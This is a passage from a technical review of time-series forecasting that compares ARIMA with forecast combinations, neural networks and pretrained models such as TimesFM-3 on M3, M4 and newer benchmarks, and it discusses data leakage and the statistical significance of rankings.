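For two methods with $\rho = 0.8$ this is $0.9\sigma^2$, and the root mean squared error falls by about 5%. A third method with the same correlation brings the reduction to 7%. Adding more methods cannot bring it above 11%, because the variance cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$. Lowering the correlation helps more than adding methods. With $\rho = 0.5$, two methods reduce the error by 13%. High correlations are normal, though, because much of every method's error comes from events that none of them could predict.

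A related result holds even for biased forecasts. *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) applies a formula called the ambiguity decomposition to forecasting. For the plain average of two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, it is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{4}$$

The squared error of the average of two forecasts equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. It is never larger than that mean, and it is smaller whenever the forecasts differ. If the outcome is 100 and the forecasts are 94 and 104, the squared errors are 36 and 16, with a mean of 26. The forecasts differ by 10, and a quarter of 10 squared is 25. Subtracting 25 from 26 gives 1, the squared error of the average forecast, 99.

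Similarly, *Foundation or Formula?* notes that the absolute error of an average forecast is never larger than the mean absolute error of the forecasts being averaged. With two forecasts, it is smaller only if the outcome falls between them. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 104 and 110 miss by 4 and 10, and their average misses by 7, the same as their mean error. Under both guarantees, the best individual forecast can still be more accurate than the average.

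### When averaging fails

One poor method can spoil an average. Suppose the second of two unbiased methods has a root mean squared error $s$ times that of the first. Their average beats the first method only if

$$s < \sqrt{3+\rho^2} - \rho$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ the limit is 1.11, so adding a second method whose errors are more than 11% larger makes the average worse than the first method alone. With $\rho = 0.5$ the limit is 1.30. Holt's method made Comb less accurate in this way on M4's hourly data.

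In one of the simulations in *Foundation or Formula?*, ARIMA beat the average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta. A seasonal ARIMA process generated monthly series whose seasonal pattern drifts over time. Theta assumes a fixed pattern, and its MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 known values to 4.16 with 200. With 96 values, ETS also failed because of a software fault, and the average had about twice ARIMA's error.

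Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the methods share. If each method's forecasts are too high by $b$ on average, the mean squared error of the combined forecast includes $b^2$, however many methods are averaged. This happens when every method projects steady growth and the growth then stops. Biases in opposite directions cancel, which may be part of the reason Comb works. If its three members start from the same level and slope, and $\phi = 0.8$, Comb projects about half of Holt's trend six periods ahead, so it extrapolates about as conservatively as Theta.

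Taking the median of the forecasts protects against a single extreme forecast. For forecasts of 98, 102, 104 and 180, the mean is 121, while the median drops the highest and lowest and averages the other two, giving 103. But the median ignores the extreme forecast even when it is right, and it lacks the guarantees above. In the same simulations, the median of ARIMA, ETS and Theta was slightly less accurate than their mean, with an average MASE of 1.71 against 1.66.

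### Averages on the M3 data

In the rerun of M3 with newer software, the simple average of the ETS and auto.arima forecasts matched Theta's accuracy, though neither program did so alone. The average had an sMAPE of 12.77%, 4% lower than the mean of the two programs' sMAPEs. If the formula for the variance of an average applies roughly to percentage errors, the correlation between the two programs' errors was about 0.84.

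Averaging can improve forecasts even when the methods come from the same family. Free Range Stats averaged the forecasts of auto.arima and X-13, which also selects ARIMA models, and the average beat both programs on every measure. It did so even though X-13 failed on 14% of the series, where the test substituted auto.arima's forecast and averaging therefore changed nothing.

R-bloggers' *A forecast ensemble benchmark*, a 2018 post by Hyndman, tries all fifteen combinations of four methods on M3: ETS, auto.arima, Theta and a forecast that repeats the value from a year earlier. The average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta came out best. These are the MASEs:

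| M3 data | Average of the three | Theta | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | **0.828** | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Quarterly | **1.064** | 1.117 | 1.170 | 1.190 |
| Yearly | **2.690** | 2.774 | 2.860 | 2.964 |
| Other | **1.805** | 2.271 | 1.814 | 1.832 |

The average beat all three members in every group. On the monthly, quarterly and yearly data, its error was 3% to 5% lower than the best member's. On the "other" series, Theta was much worse than the rest, and the average beat the best member by only 0.5%.

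### M4 entries that include ARIMA

Makridakis and colleagues found that combinations also took most of the top places in M4. Smyl's hybrid won, and most of the entries just behind it combined ARIMA with other methods, differing mainly in how they set the weights.

The runner-up, *FFORMA* (feature-based forecast model averaging), based its weights on other series. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) started with a large collection of series whose later values they knew. They ran nine methods on each series, including auto.arima, ETS and Theta, and calculated 42 features, such as the strength of its trend. They then trained a model built from many small decision trees to turn the features into nine weights, aiming to make the weighted average accurate across the whole collection. For a new series, the program calculates the features, uses the model to get the weights and averages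 the nine forecasts. MetaARIMA later used features in a similar way, but to pick a single ARIMA model.

The third-placed entry set the weights from each series' own recent past. Pawlikowski and Chorowska (2018), in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models*, describe these steps:

1. They sort the series by frequency and, for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, by whether they have a trend or a seasonal pattern.
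2. For each class they start with a pool of no-change forecasts, smoothing methods, Theta, auto.arima and regression lines. They remove the models one at a time, starting with the least accurate, and put a model back if the average gets worse without it on held-back data.
3. For each series, they test the remaining models on one-step-ahead forecasts of recent values, ten of them for a monthly series.
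4. For most frequencies, they weight each model by one over the square of its average error. A model with an error of 5% gets four times the weight of one with 10%.

Neither averaging every model nor averaging only the top few was ever the best choice. Including a no-change forecast often improved the average, even though that forecast was frequently the worst model by itself. For daily data, though, no average clearly beat the no-change forecast, so Pawlikowski and Chorowska used it alone for about 90% of those series.

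Fiorucci and Louzada (2020), in *GROEC*, combined only Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, also weighting each method by its accuracy on earlier parts of each series. Their combination came fifth for both point forecasts and prediction intervals.

*A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes the entry that placed sixth in M4. It used the median of four forecasts, so it had no weights to estimate. The forecasts came from ETS, auto.arima, complex exponential smoothing (a variant that can produce curved trends) and DOTM (a version of Theta that adjusts more closely to each series). The entry's prediction intervals, which also placed sixth, used the median of the four upper limits and the median of the four lower limits. On simulated monthly series, the method took 1.6 to 3.2 times as long to run as auto.arima alone.

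The simplest combination rule, a plain mean, placed third on M4's yearly data when applied to forecasts from ARIMA, Theta and TBATS, as Shaub (2020) reports in *Fast and accurate yearly time series forecasting with forecast combinations*. TBATS is a smoothing model with ARMA terms for the remaining errors. According to Makridakis and Petropoulos, the ranking excludes entrants from the university unit that helped organise M4.

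The plain average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta was not an M4 entry, but *Foundation or Formula?* scores it beside the real entries on 1,000 of the longer monthly series:

| Method | Weighting | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | Learned from other series | 0.831 |
| Pawlikowski and Chorowska | From recent errors | 0.849 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | Median | 0.858 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | From earlier errors | 0.860 |
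| ARIMA, ETS and Theta | Plain mean | 0.868 |
| ARIMA alone | – | 0.891 |
| ETS alone | – | 0.900 |
| Theta alone | – | 0.926 |

The plain mean achieves more than a third of FFORMA's improvement over ARIMA without any training. Fiorucci and Louzada's weights improved only slightly on the plain mean of nearly the same three methods. FFORMA's larger lead over the plain mean reflects both its weights and its wider pool of methods, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

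Averaging helps ARIMA most when the history is short. In a further test on the same series, the methods saw only the last two, four or eight years of data. The MASEs were:

| History available | Average of the three | ARIMA | ETS | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | **1.096** | 1.175 | 1.129 | 1.150 |
| 48 months | **0.955** | 1.019 | 0.996 | 1.011 |
| 96 months | **0.947** | 0.979 | 0.995 | 1.003 |
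| All | **0.929** | 0.939 | 0.966 | 1.006 |

The average's advantage over ARIMA shrinks from 7% with two years of data to 1% with the full history. This is probably due to mistakes in choosing and estimating a model, which are larger in short series. Averaging can cancel some of these mistakes because they differ between methods more than the effects of future shocks do.

### How much of the gain comes from ARIMA

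Petropoulos and Svetunkov report how much higher each method's sMAPE was than that of the median of their forecasts, and how often each method's forecast was one of the middle two. In the table, CES stands for complex exponential smoothing.

| M4 data | ETS | CES | ARIMA | DOTM | Forecasts using ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | +12.3% | +10.8% | +11.0% | +0.1% | 58% |
| Quarterly | +5.1% | +8.0% | +6.5% | +3.0% | 53% |
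| Monthly | +5.2% | +6.7% | +4.6% | +3.6% | 45% |
| Weekly | +5.5% | +21.4% | +0.7% | +14.6% | 42% |
| Daily | +4.5% | +2.1% | +7.1% | +2.2% | 50% |
| Hourly | +10.5% | +124.2% | +4.3% | +6.2% | 46% |

The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so each method would be used half the time if none were more extreme than the others. ARIMA is used close to half the time at every data frequency, but that does not prove that it helped. Its forecast was among the middle two most often on yearly data, where the median was no more accurate than DOTM alone, and least often on weekly data, where ARIMA was the best of the four methods by sMAPE.

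Using the median helped on the hourly series. Complex exponential smoothing was very inaccurate there, and a plain mean of the four forecasts had an sMAPE 16% higher than the median's. Over all 100,000 series, the mean and the median were almost equally accurate.

Measuring ARIMA's contribution to an average requires averaging the other methods without it. The R-bloggers post includes this test, since one of its fifteen combinations is ETS with Theta. The average with ARIMA won, but the post's code picks the winner by the lowest MASE in any group of data, which is always a monthly result because MASEs are lowest on monthly series. The test therefore shows that ARIMA improved the average on M3's monthly data, but not whether it did so on the yearly and quarterly data. The post gives no scores for the losing combinations, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

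By the variance formula, if three methods are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, removing one from the average raises its root mean squared error by roughly 2%. If ARIMA is less accurate than the other two, its contribution shrinks, and it reaches zero when ARIMA's errors are about 6% larger than theirs. On M3's monthly data, ARIMA's MASE was only 0.3% above the mean of the ETS and Theta scores, so ARIMA should have contributed nearly the full 2%. It was 4% above on quarterly data and 5% above on yearly data, so ARIMA should have contributed well under 1% there.

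ARIMA may add the most on weekly data. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) combines a version of ARIMA with Theta, TBATS and a neural network. The ensemble had a lower average sMAPE on M4's weekly series than any original entry, but it was built after the outcomes were public.

### Why some combinations do better than others

*Why do some combinations perform better than others* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2020) names three influences on a combination's performance: the accuracy of the methods, their diversity, and the robustness of the rule that combines them. The first two correspond to $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ in the variance formula. A robust rule limits the error that one bad forecast or one badly estimated weight can cause.

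They tested this explanation on FFORMA's nine methods. They removed methods with low accuracy or with errors highly correlated with another method's, then combined the rest with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme forecasts before averaging. The median of four forecasts is also a trimmed mean, since it averages the middle two. Their combination was almost as accurate as FFORMA, so choosing methods carefully can provide most of the benefit of learned weights. Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, also complain that forecasters usually don't consider whether every method belongs in the pool.

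Lichtendahl and Winkler also measured accuracy risk, the risk of a bad forecast. A trimmed mean of either their selected methods or all nine had a lower risk than both FFORMA and the plain mean. This matters to someone forecasting a single series, who cannot offset one very bad forecast with thousands of good ones. Shaub similarly attributed the yearly entry's success to avoiding poor forecasts rather than beating the best individual models.

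Good methods whose errors differ are hard to find. *Correlation analysis of forecasting methods* (2020) found that the errors of M4's ten best entries were correlated, largely because many of them combine the same well-known techniques. After the competition, Petropoulos took the median of the six best entries' forecasts. Makridakis and Petropoulos report that this median had a significantly better average rank than any single entry, but did only about as well as the six on the official accuracy measures.

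Forecasters disagree about whether weights are worth estimating. The plain average often beats more elaborate schemes, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle, and *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (2020) notes that it has no parameters to estimate. For two unbiased methods, the weight on the first that minimises the squared error is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

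With $\rho = 0.8$, equally accurate methods should each get 50% of the weight. If the second method's errors are 10% larger, the first should get 73%, and if they are 25% larger, the first should get all the weight. The best weight is therefore very sensitive to the ratio of the two error sizes. If the errors are roughly normal, estimating that ratio from ten past errors per method gives a standard error of about 19%, which is far too imprecise to set the weight well. Even the ideal weights improve little on equal weights, reducing the root mean squared error by only 1.2% when the second method's errors are 10% larger.

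Learning the weights from many series reduces this problem, and Montero-Manso and colleagues beat a simple combination that way. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 real datasets and found that learned combinations were significantly more accurate than simple ones. The puzzle therefore mostly affects forecasters who must estimate the weights from one short series.

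## Retests against neural networks and pretrained models

Neural networks did poorly in M4 unless, like Smyl's hybrid, they learned from many series at once. Researchers have since tested much larger networks on the M3 and M4 data. More recently they have also tested pretrained models, large networks that a developer trains once on a huge collection of series and that users apply to new series without refitting. ARIMA now ranks below these models on the main public benchmarks. On series like those in M3 and M4, the gap is smaller, and ARIMA is still ahead in some controlled tests.

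### Networks fitted to one series at a time

In March 2018, while M4 was still running, Makridakis and colleagues published a comparison of ten machine-learning methods and eight statistical ones on 1,045 of the longer monthly series from M3. After a first round of one-month-ahead tests, they kept only the two best machine-learning methods, both simple neural networks, for forecasts up to 18 months ahead. These are averages over all 18 months, with computing time as a multiple of a no-change forecast's:

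| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 10.89 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Comb | 10.97 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| Damped trend | 11.02 | 0.92 | 2.1 |
| ETS | 11.26 | 0.92 | 57 |
| **ARIMA** | **11.28** | **0.89** | **74** |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 12.29 | 0.96 | 246 |
| Naïve 2 | 12.77 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

ARIMA had the lowest MASE, by 0.01, but ranked sixth on sMAPE and took about 43 times as long as Theta. It was the most accurate method on both measures over the first six months but lost its lead on sMAPE after that.

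The networks lost even though the comparison favored them. Makridakis and colleagues prepared the data for all the machine-learning methods in the way that had given the multi-layer perceptron its best MASE on the withheld values. Several of these methods overfitted the known history. In the one-month-ahead tests, a radial basis function network's squared error on that history was about a third smaller than ARIMA's, but its forecasts had an sMAPE of 9.6%, compared with 7.2% for ARIMA and 8.6% for Naïve 2.

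Each network learned from a single series of at most 126 values, which is very little data for a model that assumes almost nothing about trends or seasons. The 2018 result was therefore a fair test of small networks fitted this way, but it didn't test what a network could learn from thousands of series.

### Networks trained on many series at once

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, tested that on M3. They took four kinds of network from GluonTS, Amazon's forecasting toolkit, and trained each on all the series together. They trained 50 copies of each kind from different random starting points and used the median forecast. A larger "deep ensemble" took the median of all 200 copies. Their table of sMAPEs for the 3,003 series also includes N-BEATS, an ensemble of networks that another team had developed:

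| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 15.29 | 8.79 | 13.07 | 12.27 |
| N-BEATS | 15.93 | 8.84 | 13.11 | 12.37 |
| DeepAR | 15.42 | 9.00 | 13.64 | 12.71 |
| Median of ETS and ARIMA | 16.49 | 9.50 | 13.83 | 13.04 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 8.96 | 13.89 | 13.05 |
| ETS | 17.00 | 9.68 | 14.14 | 13.34 |
| **ARIMA** | **17.10** | **10.01** | **14.90** | **13.94** |
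| WaveNet | 18.36 | 13.62 | 13.84 | 13.96 |

ARIMA's average error was 14% larger than the deep ensemble's. In a test on average ranks, the ensemble was significantly better than every other method, including the median of ETS and ARIMA. The result held when the researchers moved the cut-off back by one full horizon to forecast an earlier stretch of each series. Among the individual networks, only DeepAR beat Theta overall, and WaveNet was no better than ARIMA.

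The networks' advantage came mostly at long horizons. On the same 1,045 monthly series as in 2018, ARIMA had an sMAPE of 8.0% one month ahead, better than the deep ensemble's 8.6%. Eighteen months ahead, ARIMA's was 16.5% and the ensemble's 13.8%. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that this had to do with how the methods estimate their coefficients. ARIMA software minimises the errors of one-step-ahead forecasts and then chains these forecasts together to reach longer horizons, while the networks minimise the error over the whole horizon.

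To check this, they fitted Holt's method twice, once to minimise one-step errors and once to minimise the average error over 18 steps. The 18-step version was worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Part of ARIMA's weakness at long horizons may therefore come from the usual way of estimating it, which a forecaster could change while keeping the model.

The 2022 figures for ARIMA are uncertain. Its average sMAPE on the 1,045 series was 11.98%, against 11.28% in the 2018 study of the same series. The earlier study first applied a power transformation, which may explain the difference. That 0.70-point gap is larger than the gap between the 2018 ARIMA figure and any of the four single network types, whose errors ranged from 11.25% to 11.51%.

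The deep ensemble needed far more computing time to achieve its accuracy. For the 1,045 series, ARIMA took 44 minutes, while the ensemble took more than 14 days after about 7,300 hours of tuning. An ensemble of about 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate with a third of the computation needed to run it.

Networks can still do badly without such effort. In *Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods*, Sekitani and Murakami (2022) compared 31 methods on all 100,000 M4 series. Theta had an OWA of 0.886 and automatic ARIMA 0.929. The best machine-learning method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at 0.955. Every other machine-learning method did worse than Naïve 2, including DeepAR, which scored 1.342. Sekitani and Murakami used Amazon's hosted version of DeepAR and describe no tuning, whereas tuning DeepAR alone took over 3,000 hours in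 the M3 retest.

The rerun's scores do not closely match M4's. Automatic ARIMA's yearly OWA was 1.059 in the rerun and 0.892 in M4, so the comparisons within the rerun are more useful than its scores. One comparison measures how much ARIMA improves an average of forecasts, which the M3 and M4 results left unclear. A combination of Theta and the random forest scored 0.881, and adding automatic ARIMA lowered this to 0.864, the best result of all 31 methods. Adding ARIMA helped at all six frequencies, even on yearly data, where ARIMA alone did worse than Naïve 2. The overall gain of 2% is close to what the variance formula suggested for M3's monthly data.

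The best of the more recent single networks have only a small advantage over ARIMA on M3. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on data from the first M competition, M3, M4 and the tourism competition, and compared them with ETS and ARIMA. They averaged the MASE so that every frequency counted equally. With their preferred training method, the two best networks scored 1.65 and 1.68 on M3, compared with 1.69 for ARIMA, and the other three scored between 1.90 and 2.80. ETS did best, at 1.48. On M4, four of the five networks beat ARIMA, and the best scored 1.99, compared with 2.35 for ARIMA and 2.03 for ETS.

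### Pretrained models on current benchmarks

Training a network still requires a collection of series and considerable skill, but pretrained models remove both requirements. Google Research released one such model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. It has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion values, some of them synthetic. The model cuts a series into patches of 32 values and processes them much as a language model processes words. For each future period it returns nine percentiles of the predicted distribution, from the 10th to the 90th, and the middle one serves as the point forecast. The user does not have to choose orders or estimate coefficients.

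Developers compare these models mainly on two public benchmarks: GIFT-Eval, which has 97 forecasting tasks, and fev-bench, which has 100 (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, *fev-bench*, 2025). Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, report the September 2026 standings on these two benchmarks and on TIME, a newer one. The GIFT-Eval and TIME columns below show MASE relative to a seasonal no-change forecast, so lower is better. The fev-bench column shows the skill score, which is the average percentage by which a model's error across a range of percentiles is lower than that of the same forecast, so higher is better.

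| Model | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (Google) | 0.667 | 48.7 | 0.640 |
| Toto-2.0, largest version (Datadog) | 0.696 | 44.4 | 0.642 |
| TiRex-2 (NX-AI) | 0.697 | 45.5 | – |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 0.698 | 47.3 | 0.662 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (Google) | 0.705 | 42.2 | 0.669 |
| Seasonal no-change forecast | 1.000 | 0.0 | 1.000 |

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also ranks TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 highest among 29 methods on fev-bench. The TabPFN-3.5 model came sixth, although it is a general model for tabular data and its developers did not tune it for time series.

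GIFT-Eval and fev-bench both include automatic ARIMA as a baseline, and it ranks well below the top in both. Meyer and colleagues leave the traditional statistical entries out of their tables and describe them as "systematically outperformed". ARIMA lost much more clearly here than in M3 or M4, but these benchmarks differ from those competitions in ways that put ARIMA at a disadvantage.

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench differ from M4 partly in the frequency of their data. M4 consists mostly of yearly, quarterly and monthly series, but Shchur and colleagues count only 7 of GIFT-Eval's 55 datasets and 15 of fev-bench's 96 at those frequencies. Most of the rest are weekly, daily, hourly or finer, and overlapping daily and weekly cycles are hard to model with a standard seasonal ARIMA.

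Another possible explanation for the lead is extra information. In fev-bench, 46 tasks come with related variables such as prices, promotions or weather, which an ARIMA model of the series alone ignores. Meyer and colleagues ran the smaller of their two models with and without these variables. On the 30 tasks where some future values of the variables were known, such as planned promotions, using them raised the model's skill score from 36.7 to 43.0. The variables explain some of the lead on those tasks, but most of it remains without them.

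When a method crashes or runs out of time on a fev-bench task, the organisers give it the score of the seasonal no-change forecast. This rule can penalise slow methods, such as automatic ARIMA, on long series.

### Test series in the training data

M3's withheld values have been public since 2000 and M4's since 2018. A pretrained model may have seen them in training, in which case a good score partly measures memory. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. In documented cases, overlap between training and test data had improved test scores by more than 50%.

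Such overlap is hard to detect because people rename, rescale and republish datasets. One collection of electricity data appears under at least three names in different archives. A developer who excludes a dataset by name can therefore still train on a copy.

Meyer and colleagues also describe an indirect kind of leakage. Suppose a model trains only on German share prices up to the end of 2020 and is then tested on American share prices for March 2020. Its training data include the pandemic's effect on a closely related series, which a real forecaster in February 2020 could not have known. A mild form of this leakage could also have affected the 2022 retest on M3, since the networks trained on all the histories together and those histories end at different dates.

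Whether the training data included M4 series varies by model. According to *Foundation or Formula?*, the developers of the original Chronos models trained them on the monthly M4 series without the final 18 values. That is legitimate, and much like what Smyl did in the competition, but it means that the models were not forecasting unfamiliar series. The documented real-world training data for TimesFM-3 exclude the monthly M4 dataset, although copies of individual series could have been included through other sources.

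Leakage probably does not explain the whole advantage of pretrained models. TIME consists of 50 recent datasets chosen to lie outside the public training collections, and pretrained models still beat the seasonal no-change forecast on them by a wide margin. But that forecast is a weak baseline, and a fair comparison with ARIMA needs data that cannot have been in any model's training set.

### Simulated series

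*Foundation or Formula?* solves the problem by generating new series. Its researchers, at Alexandria University, used nine known processes:

- four ARIMA processes, one of them seasonal
- an exponential smoothing process with a trend and a seasonal pattern
- an autoregressive process whose volatility changes over time
- a level that jumps once
- growth that slows and levels off
- demand that is zero in most periods

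No ARIMA or smoothing model correctly describes the last three. The researchers generated 200 series for each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), which makes 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. Every method then forecast the next 12 values. The researchers fixed the processes, methods and tests in writing before producing any forecasts.

To see how badly each method can fail, they divided its average MASE in each scenario by the lowest average MASE in that scenario. A ratio of 1 means that the method was the best, and 2 means that its errors were on average twice as large as the best method's.

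| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst, without two-cycle seasonal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| **Automatic ARIMA** | **1.03** | **2.22** | **1.62** |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal no-change | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

Automatic ARIMA was the strongest of the classical methods. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly less accurate in 9, with no clear difference in the other 16. When TimesFM-3 was compared with the average of the three classical methods, 30 scenarios showed a significant difference, and TimesFM-3 was more accurate in 27 of them.

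ARIMA did best on the seasonal ARIMA data. With 48, 96 or 200 monthly values, or at least four years of data, its errors were 21% to 24% smaller than TimesFM-3's. The classical methods were given the seasonal period of 12, while TimesFM-3 had to infer it. Giving TimesFM-3 the time of year as an extra input made its forecasts worse in seven of eight seasonal scenarios.

With only 24 values, or two yearly cycles, the result reversed. The ARIMA program chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 series, so its forecasts left out the yearly pattern. Its MASE was 2.28, against 1.32 for TimesFM-3 and just over 1.0 for repeating last year's values. The R version, auto.arima, did worse, with 2.87. An ARIMA process had generated every series, but two cycles were too few for the program to select a seasonal model.

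Having to choose the orders also made ARIMA less accurate on the non-seasonal data. The researchers had expected ARIMA to win on series that an ARIMA process had generated, but TimesFM-3 was generally at least as accurate on the simplest ones. When they gave the ARIMA software the true orders, so that it only had to estimate the coefficients, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 ARIMA scenarios. On non-seasonal ARIMA series with 24 values, having to choose the orders made automatic ARIMA's errors 10% to 14% larger, which is several times the average improvement that MetaARIMA achieved on real data by choosing orders better.

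Other pretrained models had larger worst ratios than TimesFM-3 on the same series. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, so none of these was clearly safer than ARIMA. The ratio also depends on how accurate the competing methods are. In a later version with random parameters, the classical methods had to test for seasonality themselves, and the worst ratios of ARIMA and TimesFM-3 were almost equal, at 1.58 and 1.55. ARIMA's forecasts in its worst scenario had not improved, but the best available forecast there was much less accurate because the seasonal no-change rule was no longer given the yearly period.

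ARIMA was the safer choice at longer horizons. The researchers repeated the simulation with 48 periods to forecast. Excluding the process with slowing growth, ARIMA's worst ratio over periods 25 to 48 was 1.41, compared with 1.80 for TimesFM-3. The slowing-growth series with 200 known values had already levelled off near 200 and stayed there, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last period. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast a decline. ARIMA's errors on these series were less than a third of TimesFM-3's, and a no-change forecast was better still.

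The demand series show a weakness of the MASE. TimesFM-3's errors were more than 20% smaller than those of any general classical method, but forecasting zero for every period did even better. A shop that followed the zero forecasts would keep running out of stock, but they score well because forecasts near the median have low MASE, and the median is zero when about 70% of the values are zero.

The simulation is poor at predicting which method will do better on a particular real series. For each of 1,000 monthly M4 series, the researchers found the most similar simulated series and used them to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA. The correlation between the predicted and actual results was 0.06.

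### M4 series and new economic data

The researchers scored forecasts of the same 1,000 M4 series over the official test period. The table adds the pretrained models and Comb to some of the results given earlier. The last column shows how often the outcome fell inside an interval meant to contain it 80% of the time.

| Method | OWA | Outcomes inside 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.831 | – |
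| Smyl's hybrid | 0.848 | – |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 80% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 78% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 76% |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 | 79% |
| **ARIMA** | **0.891** | **78%** |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.900 | 80% |
| Comb | 0.911 | – |

TimesFM-3's OWA was 3% lower than ARIMA's and less than 1% lower than the plain mean's. FFORMA, a method from 2018, did better than every pretrained model, though its makers had fitted its weights for this kind of data. TimesFM-3's MASE, averaged over up to three test periods for each series, was 0.914 and ARIMA's was 0.923, but the difference was not significant.

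These series have long histories, with a median of 281 months, which suits ARIMA. With only the last 24 months of each series, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, 11% lower than ARIMA's and 5% lower than the plain mean's. With 48 months, TimesFM-3 and the mean were level. On M4 data, pretraining therefore helps most when a single series contains too little information to choose and estimate a model. TimesFM-3 may also have benefited from earlier exposure to the M4 data, which this test cannot rule out.

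The researchers therefore also used data newer than the models. They forecast 101 monthly series on the American economy from January 2025 to June 2026, using the previous 20 years of data. The documented training data for TimesFM-3 end in 2023. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the plain mean of the three classical methods at 0.556, while TimesFM-3 had 0.607. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far. Its median MASE was 0.426, close to ARIMA's 0.411. The only significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods was that it beat the seasonal no-change forecast.

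This is the cleanest comparison on real data, because the models cannot have memorised the outcomes. But it is small, many of the 101 series move together, and all the forecasts cover the same 18 months, so a single unusual period could favour one method across all the series. For this type of data, the result does not support the large gap seen on the public benchmarks, but it also does not show that ARIMA is better than TimesFM-3.

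Computing time was once an argument for ARIMA but now counts against it. On seasonal series of 96 values, automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor, using several cores, and Theta took 0.01. Google has already trained TimesFM-3, so users avoid the two weeks of computing that the deep ensemble needed on M3. Its licence forbids commercial use without a separate agreement, but TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2, which were about as accurate on the M4 series, have licences that allow commercial use.

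## How far the rankings can be trusted

ARIMA was clearly behind Theta in M3, almost level with it in M4, and ahead of it in some later tests. Such rankings depend partly on luck, and on the error measure, the software and the series the organisers collected. Researchers have also had more than two decades to adjust their methods to M3's test data, whose actual values are known. Theta's lead over ARIMA in M3 holds up fairly well against these objections, but most of the smaller gaps do not.

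### Chance

Forecasting researchers often test for chance with ranks, because a few huge errors can dominate an average. The usual procedure is multiple comparisons with the best, or MCB. The researcher ranks all the methods on every series and averages each method's ranks. With $k$ methods and $N$ series, two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is larger than

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

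This is the version in *E-STGCN* (2024), a study of air-pollution forecasts. The square root is the standard error of the gap when all the methods are equally good and their ranks are random. The multiplier $q$ grows with the number of methods because, with more methods, some pair is more likely to look far apart by chance. At the 5% level, $q$ is 2.57 for four methods and 3.27 for twelve.

Open Forecasting's *Accuracy of forecasting methods* gives an example using simulated errors for four methods on 100 series. Two methods must differ by 0.47 places in the ranking for the difference to be significant. One method had the lowest mean error and another the lowest median, but the test found no significant difference between these two and a third. The fourth was significantly worse than the best two.

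With twelve methods and all 100,000 M4 series, a gap of only 0.053 places is enough to be significant. In the ranking by Löning and Király, ARIMA was 0.03 places behind Theta and 0.02 behind Comb, so neither difference is significant. ARIMA's lead of 0.17 places over damped-trend smoothing is significant by this test, although the two have almost the same average sMAPE.

The formula is valid only if the series are independent, and M4's are not. According to Makridakis and colleagues, a team from the University of Tartu came second on daily data partly by noticing that some of the series were highly correlated. In a large collection, even a weak correlation matters. If the difference in rank between two methods had an average correlation of 0.001 from one series to another, the 100,000 series would provide about as much information as 990 independent ones. The gap required for significance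 would rise to about 0.53 places, and ARIMA's lead over damped-trend smoothing would no longer be significant.

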